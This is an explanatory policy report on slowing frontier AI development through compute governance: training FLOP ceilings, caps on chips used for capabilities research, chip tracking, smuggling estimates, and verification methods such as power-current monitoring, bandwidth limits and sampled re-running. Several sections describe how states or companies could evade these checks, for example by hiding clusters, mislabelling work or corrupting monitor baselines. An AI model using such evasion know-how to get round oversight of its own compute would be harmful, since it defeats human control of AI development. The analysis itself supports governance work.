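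By this formula, Miotti and colleagues' speed limit is much stricter than their ceiling on total FLOP, if the speed limit applies to each training cluster. A cluster with a rated speed at the limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s has about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would need nearly eight years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, and in one year it could do only about a quarter of the computation that went into Grok 4.

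### Limits on the share of a company's chips

Neither a ceiling on runs nor a speed limit directly restricts how much research a company does. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that this matters because a rule that only delayed large training runs would let better algorithms pile up unused, which he calls a "software overhang". Abilities could then jump suddenly once regulators approved the next run, and rivals could steal the algorithms in the meantime. A limit on the share of chips used for research also slows the experiments.

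The most detailed version of this idea is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), a plan by two members of the AI Futures Project. It would first have companies disclose how they use their chips, and then move chips away from "capabilities R&D", meaning research and development that makes models more capable.

Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, the type of chip, the time used, and details such as the model, code and data involved. The company would also note whether customers' conversations were later used for training. It would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit and classify the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Any job that improves capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training itself, and running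 AI agents that assist with any of these.

The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Each disclosure would include an estimated error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. These projects would be chosen at random, weighted by computing power, so a large mislabelled project would be likely to be included.

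Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an example company. The published figures are rounded and do not quite add up to 100%.

| Use of chips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Kokotajlo cited roughly half as the share that leading laboratories devote to research. The company in the example devotes more, so a real company might have less to give up. The plan is looser than the one Lifland and colleagues suggested in August, which would have left at most 5% for capabilities work.

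Disclosure depends on honest classification, and companies would have strong reasons to cheat. In the website version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) say the basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could do research on chips outside the audit or label capabilities work as something else, and the people responsible might not think of it as lying. They argue that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% even against a determined company. If that means six percentage points of the company's total, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, 40% more than it claims.

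### The estimate of a one-year delay

Larsen and Dean "roughly estimate" that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly build much more capable successors. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up a longer-lasting regime such as Plan A or Plan S. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

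The size of the delay depends first on how much research relies on chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. If a company cut the share of its computing power used for research from 64% to 15% and its labour stayed the same, its software would improve at about 52% of the previous pace. The true slowdown would be greater, because AI agents, which run on the same chips, now do some of the labour.

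The estimate also assumes that the explosion is close. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all give 2027 as their median forecast for when AI will surpass the best human AI researchers. If about a year of progress remains and research runs at half speed, that progress takes two years, and the resulting one-year delay is close to the published estimate. This is only a plausibility check. The same cap would cause a much longer delay if the remaining progress would otherwise have taken five years, and a very short one if it would have taken three months.

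*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of AI time horizons, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. The model assumes that AI cannot set off rapid progress through better software alone, so it is better evidence about the years before an intelligence explosion than about the explosion itself.

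The other conditions are political. The cap would have to start about six weeks after the proposal appeared, cover every company close enough to take the lead, and have working audits from the beginning. No government had adopted such a cap by early December 2026, so the January date is already very unlikely.

### What a share cap leaves open

A share cap limits the proportion of a company's chips that can be used for capabilities research, so the amount of permitted research grows with the company. If a company's fleet doubled every nine months, in line with the industry's recent growth, then after about 19 months a 15% cap would allow it as many chips for capabilities research as it had used at the start without a cap. Its progress would still be slower than without the cap, but a regulator who wanted to hold research steady would have to keep lowering the percentage.

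A share cap also doesn't rule out very large training runs. A 15% share of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have been about 255,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the most that Miotti and Aguirre would allow for one model, in under four months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes dealing with this by combining a hard cap on a developer's total research computation, a progressive tax on amounts below the cap, and a ceiling on each training run in case companies evade the first two.

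The share cap could also be paired with a deployment lag, the August proposal's limit on using new models for research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) rates the cap as about as good as the lag or slightly better, and favours using both if politically feasible. In its analysis, the cap slows progress immediately, while the lag helps more in the long run.

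There is also disagreement about whether chips should be taken from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In a case where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better, so most of the benefit in this case comes from safety research. But the regulator in the model limits how long any capability may be delayed, so the result doesn't cover the long delays that many supporters of a cap want. The result also depends on how much a given amount of computation improves safety, which nobody has measured for the systems in question.

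California may provide the first legal test. On 8 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research from April 2027. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage. It applies to developers that have spent over $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also impose a deployment lag.

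Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and support the bill, but they identify a serious weakness in it. The cap and the lag cover only work on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company might escape both by doing its research with smaller ones. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its computing power, and independent checks of the reported shares begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

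### The objection that computation is a poor proxy for danger

The loophole in SB 27 illustrates a wider objection to limits on training FLOP. Aguirre describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

Good evidence supports this objection. Scher and colleagues describe gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier in 2025, although its training used about a hundredth as much computation as Grok 4's. Lifland and colleagues think a new model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can probably already outperform larger ones from several months earlier. A ceiling can also forbid harmless work. The draft treaty has exemptions, including for medical technology and safety tests, that may allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. These exemptions would be unnecessary if total training computation were enough to identify dangerous models.

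The main reply is that computation can be measured before a model exists. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run from the model's size and the amount of data, and an inspector can compare that figure with the number of chips and the time booked. By the time a finished model can be tested, someone could already steal it. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent a great deal on a model will be under heavy pressure to use it, whatever the tests find. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests can also miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

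This reply is convincing for a regime that aims to prevent certain models from being built, because no available alternative can be applied before a model is built. It is weaker where governments are willing to let a model exist and decide afterwards how people may use it, since they can then test the model itself. It also does not help governments choose the level of the cap. Ease of measurement supports ceilings of 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP equally, and the ceilings in the proposals that rely on it differ by a factor of a thousand.

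LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Earlier rules worked this way. GovAI notes that a US executive order under President Biden, since rescinded, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but did not forbid them. Errors matter less with a filter than with a ban at the same level, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the line has to complete some paperwork and go through a review rather than abandon the model.

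Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep the ceiling but adjust it using tests. When a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than earlier models needed, regulators would lower the ceiling for the next one. This would keep computation a closer proxy for capability, but regulators would always be reacting to a model that someone has already trained, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ceiling with a substantial safety margin.

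## Tracking new chips and finding existing ones

Every cap described so far depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. A company may report truthfully that it uses 15% of its declared computing power for research, but the figure means little if it also has chips that nobody has counted. Governments would have to record new chips as factories make them and also find the roughly 20 million that the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Recording new chips is easier because few factories make them.

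### From the factory to the data centre

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most complete rules for new chips. Its inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would track each chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility.

The treaty allows a production quota but does not set one. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Owners could then replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but no country could build up a stock that would let it race ahead after leaving the treaty. Manufacturers would presumably report their output to the inspectorate. The council acts only by consensus, so either country could block the quota. The quota also needs a unit, because if it counted chips, computing power would keep growing as each generation got faster. Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise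 it, has a different purpose for tradable quotas on computing power. Governments in the 2030s use them to hold economic growth to one doubling a year.

Registration starts in the factories that make the processors and the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would follow both parts through testing, packaging and assembly, because a chip's abilities are hard to judge from the outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh trucks leaving a missile plant and X-ray some of them, but neither method would reveal much about a crate of electronics. Scher and colleagues think inspectors with closer access could recognise today's AI chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. However, designs change, and the proposed treaty leaves the exact definition to an unwritten annex. A chip written off as scrap might also still work, so the proposed treaty counts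 defective chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

Most of the processors come from Taiwan, which might not be able to sign the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement in which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States.

A mismatch between the parts delivered to a packaging plant and the chips it finishes would show that parts or chips were missing, though not where they had gone. Koopmanschap and Barten find no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield, so there are few such plants to watch.

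The treaty requires member governments to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, even within one country. The inspectorate must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. If the chips cross a border, both governments must also agree with the inspectorate on the route, who has custody and how the buyer confirms receipt. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, companies that buy AI chips would also have to register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling. The main risk during shipment is theft or diversion, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to matter more as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls.

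Once the chips are installed, the government responsible enters them in a register with their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and updates it at least every 90 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two ways to check that the chips stay where they are registered. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and set up cameras, which is possible now, or mechanisms on the chips could verify their location remotely. Scher and colleagues estimate that mechanisms secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and that fitting them to existing chips could take another year or two. Until then, inspectors would need physical access to the buildings to check the register.

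### Chip-making equipment and factories that nobody can track

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would control chip-making equipment more strictly than AI chips. Sales of AI chips between member countries would normally go through, but sales of equipment would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would consider how likely the buyer was to divert the machines or leave the treaty. An AI chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can make chips for many, and a country might join the treaty, build its own supply chain and then withdraw. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither AI chips nor equipment. They would also need approval to buy other advanced chips, which the treaty defines broadly enough to include designs more than a decade old.

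If inspectors cannot track a factory's output, the factory has to stop making AI chips until they can. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert factories will become feasible if much simpler chips become sufficient for dangerous AI, though even then a secret factory would be easier to find than a secret data centre. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks a new manufacturing method that needs no giant plant is unlikely soon, since new semiconductor processes have taken decades to mature.

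A halt to all production of AI chips was also considered for the treaty. It would leave no new chips to divert, but the world would lose the benefits of their permitted uses, and inspectors would still have to visit the factories to confirm that production had stopped. The treaty instead allows production to continue under supervision.

Halting a factory is simple only if its government cooperates. A coalition without China could stop selling machines and parts to China, but it could not inspect Chinese factories or order them to close.

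### What export controls have shown

The American effort to keep advanced chips out of China is the closest thing to a real-world test of chip tracking. The United States restricted sales of all chips above certain specifications in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

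President Trump later approved sales to China of the H200, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as far more powerful than any other AI chip that US firms sell there. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's previous generation, which in December 2025 was still the main type of chip in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The same analysis found that earlier generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years, so a chip that goes missing can matter for about that long.

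In January 2026 the US government adopted further rules as part of the same opening to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers must identify their customers much as banks do and show that those customers identify theirs. They must also certify the physical security of wherever the chips end up, and an outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than declared. Another certification covers the weights of models trained on the chips. These duties resemble several of Plan A's, but they rely on paperwork from sellers and buyers, and none requires chips to report their location. In a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo still listed chip tracking among the policies that campaigners should pursue.

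Smugglers have moved many chips past these controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and roughly a third of China's.

The documented cases add up to much less, a little under 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth of servers in China. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's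 sites. The missing 50,000 processors come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Those processors may not have gone to China, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

Epoch AI estimated its higher figure in two ways. It first scaled up the documented diversions to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000. The rough agreement between the estimates offers some support, but not strong confirmation, because both draw on some of the same cases. The first estimate also depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed a range of about 10% to 80%.

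Other evidence points to a large and fairly open trade in controlled chips. CNAS (2025), a US security think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for them. Server listings that gave a stock figure averaged around 1,200 chips. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress in 2025 that reporters had interviewed eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. He also described smugglers who learned of an inspection in advance and showed inspectors other servers bearing the serial numbers of machines already in China. A register of serial numbers therefore depends on reliable inspections, and announcing them in advance makes them weaker.

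These figures could overstate how much would leak under a treaty. US export controls ban the trade, but selling the chips is legal inside China. Under a treaty, both governments would police the trade, and a Chinese buyer would risk punishment at home. The figures could also understate the problem, because smugglers so far have mostly been companies and brokers looking for profit, whereas a government that wanted to cheat could protect its own project from the police and customs officers who are supposed to find it.

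### China's own production

Chips made in China do not appear in the American records that exposed Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI estimates that they were still only roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

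Domestic production is the part of China's chip supply that other countries can least check. An Nvidia chip leaves records in the United States, Taiwan and usually South Korea. A Huawei chip is designed and made in China, so the United States would need inspectors inside Chinese factories from the start to trust the count. China's output is starting low, which limits how much any error could matter for the first few years.

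### Declaring and consolidating existing chips

Under the treaty, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster in its territory larger than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility or declare its building, and submit its register. Owners of large data centres would keep their chips where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to send theirs to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach each site within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a country has too many sites to monitor, the inspectorate could require it to merge some.

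Governments can require the owners of clusters inside their borders to report them, demand sales records from distributors, question the technicians who build data centres, and send in the police if something looks wrong. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large sites within days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters could take longer because there might not be enough room for them at their destination. The deadline for declaring sites could also be staged, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would suit a new inspectorate, but it would give a dishonest government more time to hide chips at smaller sites.

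Mutual distrust makes this harder, because a government may find all its chips and still be unable to prove it. Barnett gives the example of military data centres, which a state may refuse to let foreigners inspect whether or not they contain anything forbidden. He also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that smuggled chips often lack the sales and financial records investigators would use to find them.

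A government may be able to find smuggled chips on its territory even when a rival cannot verify how many there are. Many of the chips smuggled into China are probably running in ordinary commercial data centres, and the Chinese government could find and declare them if it chose to. But American officials would have no reliable total to compare with the declaration. If China declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and left out another million, both the declared figure and the true total of 1.4 million would fit within Epoch AI's estimated range.

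### What a search can see

In the most careful public analysis of the search for undeclared sites, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (a draw of roughly 10 megawatts) and much harder to detect below that.

Satellite imagery is the main tool for finding existing data centres because it can be collected without the observed country's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends it as an independent check because public information about data centres is often incomplete. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water chillers. In the United States, only about 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling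 tower. Smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container whose cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records are more useful for finding large AI data centres than small ones. AI data centres tend to draw power steadily, unlike most commercial buildings, and a constant load of 10 megawatts is easy for a utility to see. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, so the records only narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to examine one by one. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and the United States alone has millions of other businesses that use about as much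 power. Investigators also need the utility's help, which a government hiding a project would not allow.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on one small study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a classifier for finding data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and four misses by one program do not prove that trained analysts would miss the same buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues give similar limits based on their own judgement. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

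The study also covered sites that nobody was trying to hide. If operators did try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten think a search could not completely rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A limit stated in megawatts will also cover more computing power over time, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

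Sales records, informants and building permits can reveal sites that a satellite would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that may lack a known owner as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is generous because it assumes that all of those chips belong to the same project. They used public information, and governments that could demand every distributor's records should be able to lower the bound. People are in some respects harder to hide than chips, since any of the engineers, suppliers and builders that a large project needs might talk, though smaller projects employ fewer of them.

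### Does the share or the number of hidden chips matter?

AI 2040 is more optimistic about finding chips. Its supplement on covert projects, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because large data centres are visible and companies such as Nvidia and TSMC have sales records. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million chips without known owners would be about 5% of the total, but they reached it without the powers governments would have under Plan A, so the estimates are compatible. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is harder to reconcile with them. On its central estimate, the hidden share of the world's computing power would fall to 1.5% only if China declared at least half of the smuggled chips.

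Scher and colleagues object to reasoning in percentages because, in their view, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, regardless of how many other chips exist. Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, likewise argues that a small share can still be enough for a large forbidden training run.

The arithmetic supports them, at least for a strict ceiling. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach two of the proposed ceilings, assuming 16-bit operations and 40% utilisation.

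| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 300,000 | 2 hours | 96 days |

The last row is 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Under the halt's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could finish a forbidden run in a month. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, a cluster that could finish a forbidden run in a useful time would have to be large enough to risk detection. The strictest ceiling is therefore the hardest to enforce against hidden chips. With today's methods, a single run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would not come close to producing superintelligence, and the treaty relies on limits on research to keep it that way. The greater danger is a hidden group that runs hundreds of experiments over several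 years and improves its methods as it goes.

AI 2040 estimates that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary. In the scenario's branch about cheating, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the open projects use around 100 million for research, so it can run far fewer experiments. However, it can read their published methods. This is one reason AI 2040 favors progress through larger training runs, which a small project cannot copy. Its team disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario and remains very uncertain about the result.

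Whether a covert project's share of computing power or its absolute number of chips matters more depends largely on whether the legal projects are advancing. While they are, as in Plan A until 2035, a covert project with half a percent of their computing power should fall further behind, so its share is a reasonable guide to the danger. Under a halt, the covert project doesn't have to keep pace with anyone, and the number of chips it has determines how soon it becomes dangerous. The same is true in Plan A once the Consortium stops raising its ceiling in 2035. By then, a project that hid its chips in 2029 would have been running for six years, and by 2040 for eleven. If it needs "more than a decade", that leaves little margin for error in the estimate.

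The same percentage of missing chips also represents more computing power as the world stock grows. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the stock was about 300,000 H100-equivalents. AI 2040 assumes a stock of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that would be three million. A government that waits until 2029 to begin tracking could therefore miss the same percentage but leave ten times as much computing power unaccounted for.

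### Phones, laptops and games consoles

No proposal discussed here would require a licence for an ordinary computer. The treaty counts any hardware that could train or run AI, but its rules apply only above 16 H100-equivalents, an amount very few individuals own. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales larger than one H100-equivalent, in case someone assembled a cluster from loose chips. Scher and colleagues decided against a register of every such sale because they expect few loose chips to remain once inspectors have catalogued the large clusters.

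Combining consumer devices into the equivalent of a data centre is difficult because each has little memory and the connections between them are slow. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips in different places, not consumer devices. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could secretly recruit that many. If better algorithms cut the computation required, that share would fall, and leaving consumer hardware alone would be less safe.

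An economic boom set off by AI could pose a risk if factories began making far more consumer devices. One proposal is to introduce tradable quotas if production were on course to reach about twice its current level. A government would limit the total computing power that consumer devices could add each year and issue permits for it, which manufacturers could buy and sell. The quotas would make devices more expensive. Manufacturers could avoid them by redesigning their chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, production would not double until the mid-2030s, which gives engineers several years to find out whether such a chip can still do everything people want from a laptop.

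## Checking what the chips are used for

A register can show that a building holds 10,000 chips, but an inspector can't tell by looking at them whether they are answering customers' questions (inference) or training a forbidden model. In Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a typical claim that an operator might have to prove is that a set of chips is doing only inference.

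The proof also has to protect the operator's secrets. Its chips hold model weights, code, customers' conversations and perhaps military work, and a rival's inspectors might want to copy them. The inspectors, in turn, have no reason to trust the operator's hardware or software. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for the hardest case, in which a government and all its companies cooperate to cheat while the inspecting government tries to steal whatever it can reach.

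Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which the operator logs what each chip did and inspectors confirm enough of the log that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so inspectors would have to account for just over 90% of the month's chip-hours to rule one out. To rule out a run spread over a whole year, they would have to account for more than 99% of the year's chip-hours.

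How much inspectors need to know depends on the rule. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only checks, which confirm that chips are running only permitted models, from checks that training stays within agreed limits. Training checks are harder but allow some training to continue. *AI 2040* would begin with inference-only checks and add verified training later, and Lui warns against putting most of the field's effort into the first step. A halt could rely mainly on inference-only checks for its largest data centres, but a slow-scaling regime could not resume training without training checks. Cankaya wants evidence about each job, because inspectors can learn little from total FLOP or the split between training and inference about whether an operator is running an unapproved model.

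### Inspectors and cameras

Governments could send inspectors into data centres immediately. The inspectors who count the chips could also check the cables and use cameras to record who enters and which machines they touch. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors also worked alongside the staff and could question them, an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and note that other agreements have used them.

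Relying on employees to talk to inspectors is more convincing when a company is hiding a project from its own government than when the government itself is hiding it, because an employee who then talks to a foreign inspector risks prison. Inspectors also learn little about the computation unless they can see code and logs, which operators most want to withhold.

Inspections cost money for salaries and travel, but their main drawback is that a foreign inspector might steal secrets or tamper with equipment. Cankaya suggests that operators could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another. Better technology would still require guards and inspectors, because every electronic monitor in Cankaya's design depends on people making sure that nobody rewires or replaces it.

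### Measuring power and limiting connections

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, and an inspector can measure the current without seeing any code or data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. A program learned the patterns of idling and permitted inference and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson mixed training with declared inference, the program detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

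It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but if that rate held across 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or ignore isolated alarms, and ignoring alarms would make it easier to miss real training.

The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. Kimpson found that leaving idle time out of the recording made the monitor sound an alarm almost constantly, which inspectors would notice. A corrupted recording is more dangerous because the monitor can miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. Scher and Thiergart had expected that classifying work from power consumption would be difficult if a determined state tried to prevent it, though perhaps feasible if inspectors could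 briefly see the code and label the recordings correctly. Kimpson's results make the method look more promising than they expected, but nobody has shown that it works across a whole data centre whose owner is trying to defeat it.

Inspectors could also measure the traffic between chips, or limit it so that large-scale training becomes impractical. Racks of servers training one model constantly exchange updates to its weights, but racks used to answer questions can mostly work separately, sending and receiving little more than text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes replacing the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ordinary ones that carry around 100 megabytes a second. A stricter version would use devices on the cables to confirm that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second.

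The table shows how long a rack would take to send out one full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight.

| Connection speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |

A conventional training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. At four bytes per token, the slowest connection could still carry about 25,000 tokens of text a second. Scher and Thiergart call such limits especially promising because they require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else.

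The limits would hamper services that handle video, and a data centre with permission to train large models could not operate under them. Their main weakness is that researchers are developing training methods that need much less communication. The delays in the table are for racks that exchange every update in full, and would be shorter for anyone who can compress the updates or send them less often. Inspectors would have to tighten the limits as such methods improved.

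### Re-running a sample of the work

The most informative check is to repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. In Cankaya's design, devices called network taps sit on the cables and compute a hash of the passing data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to isolated computers inside the data centre. Those computers run the declared model on the recorded input, compare the output with the record and check that the job was permitted. If the sample passes, the inspectors learn only that it passed.

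Sampling works because someone who wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time. Suppose a fraction f of the logged work consists of forbidden segments, all the same size, and the inspectors choose n segments at random. Each choice misses the forbidden work with probability 1 − f, so all n choices miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of catching at least one forbidden segment is then:

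**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

| Forbidden share of work | 100 segments re-run | 1,000 segments re-run | 10,000 segments re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Inspectors need about 3/f samples for a 95% chance of detecting a project that makes up a small share f of a cluster's work, however large the cluster is. But the same share of a larger fleet represents more computing power, so catching a project of a given size takes more samples as the fleet grows. For example, a project that uses 1,000 H100-equivalents for a month, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, would make up 0.005% of the work done by a world stock of 20 million. Inspectors would need about 60,000 samples to have the same chance of detecting it. If each sample is one chip-hour of work, 83 chips could re-run them all in a month. Even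 if re-running took ten times as long as the original work, fewer than a thousand chips would be enough.

The main difficulty is meeting the formula's assumptions. The log has to include every segment, because sampling can't find unrecorded work, so Cankaya adds guards, sealed-off networks and optional checks of the chips' memory. The operator must also be unable to change a record after learning which segments the inspectors have chosen. Hashes prevent this because an altered record would no longer match its hash.

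Re-running also has to separate honest records from false ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two requirements. Running the declared work must produce the recorded result, and it must be infeasible to produce a convincing record without doing the work. Compute accounting helps meet the second, because an operator whose chip-hours are all accounted for has limited computing power left for forging records. For some kinds of false record, running tests that need little computing power on every segment of a training run may work better than fully re-running a few segments.

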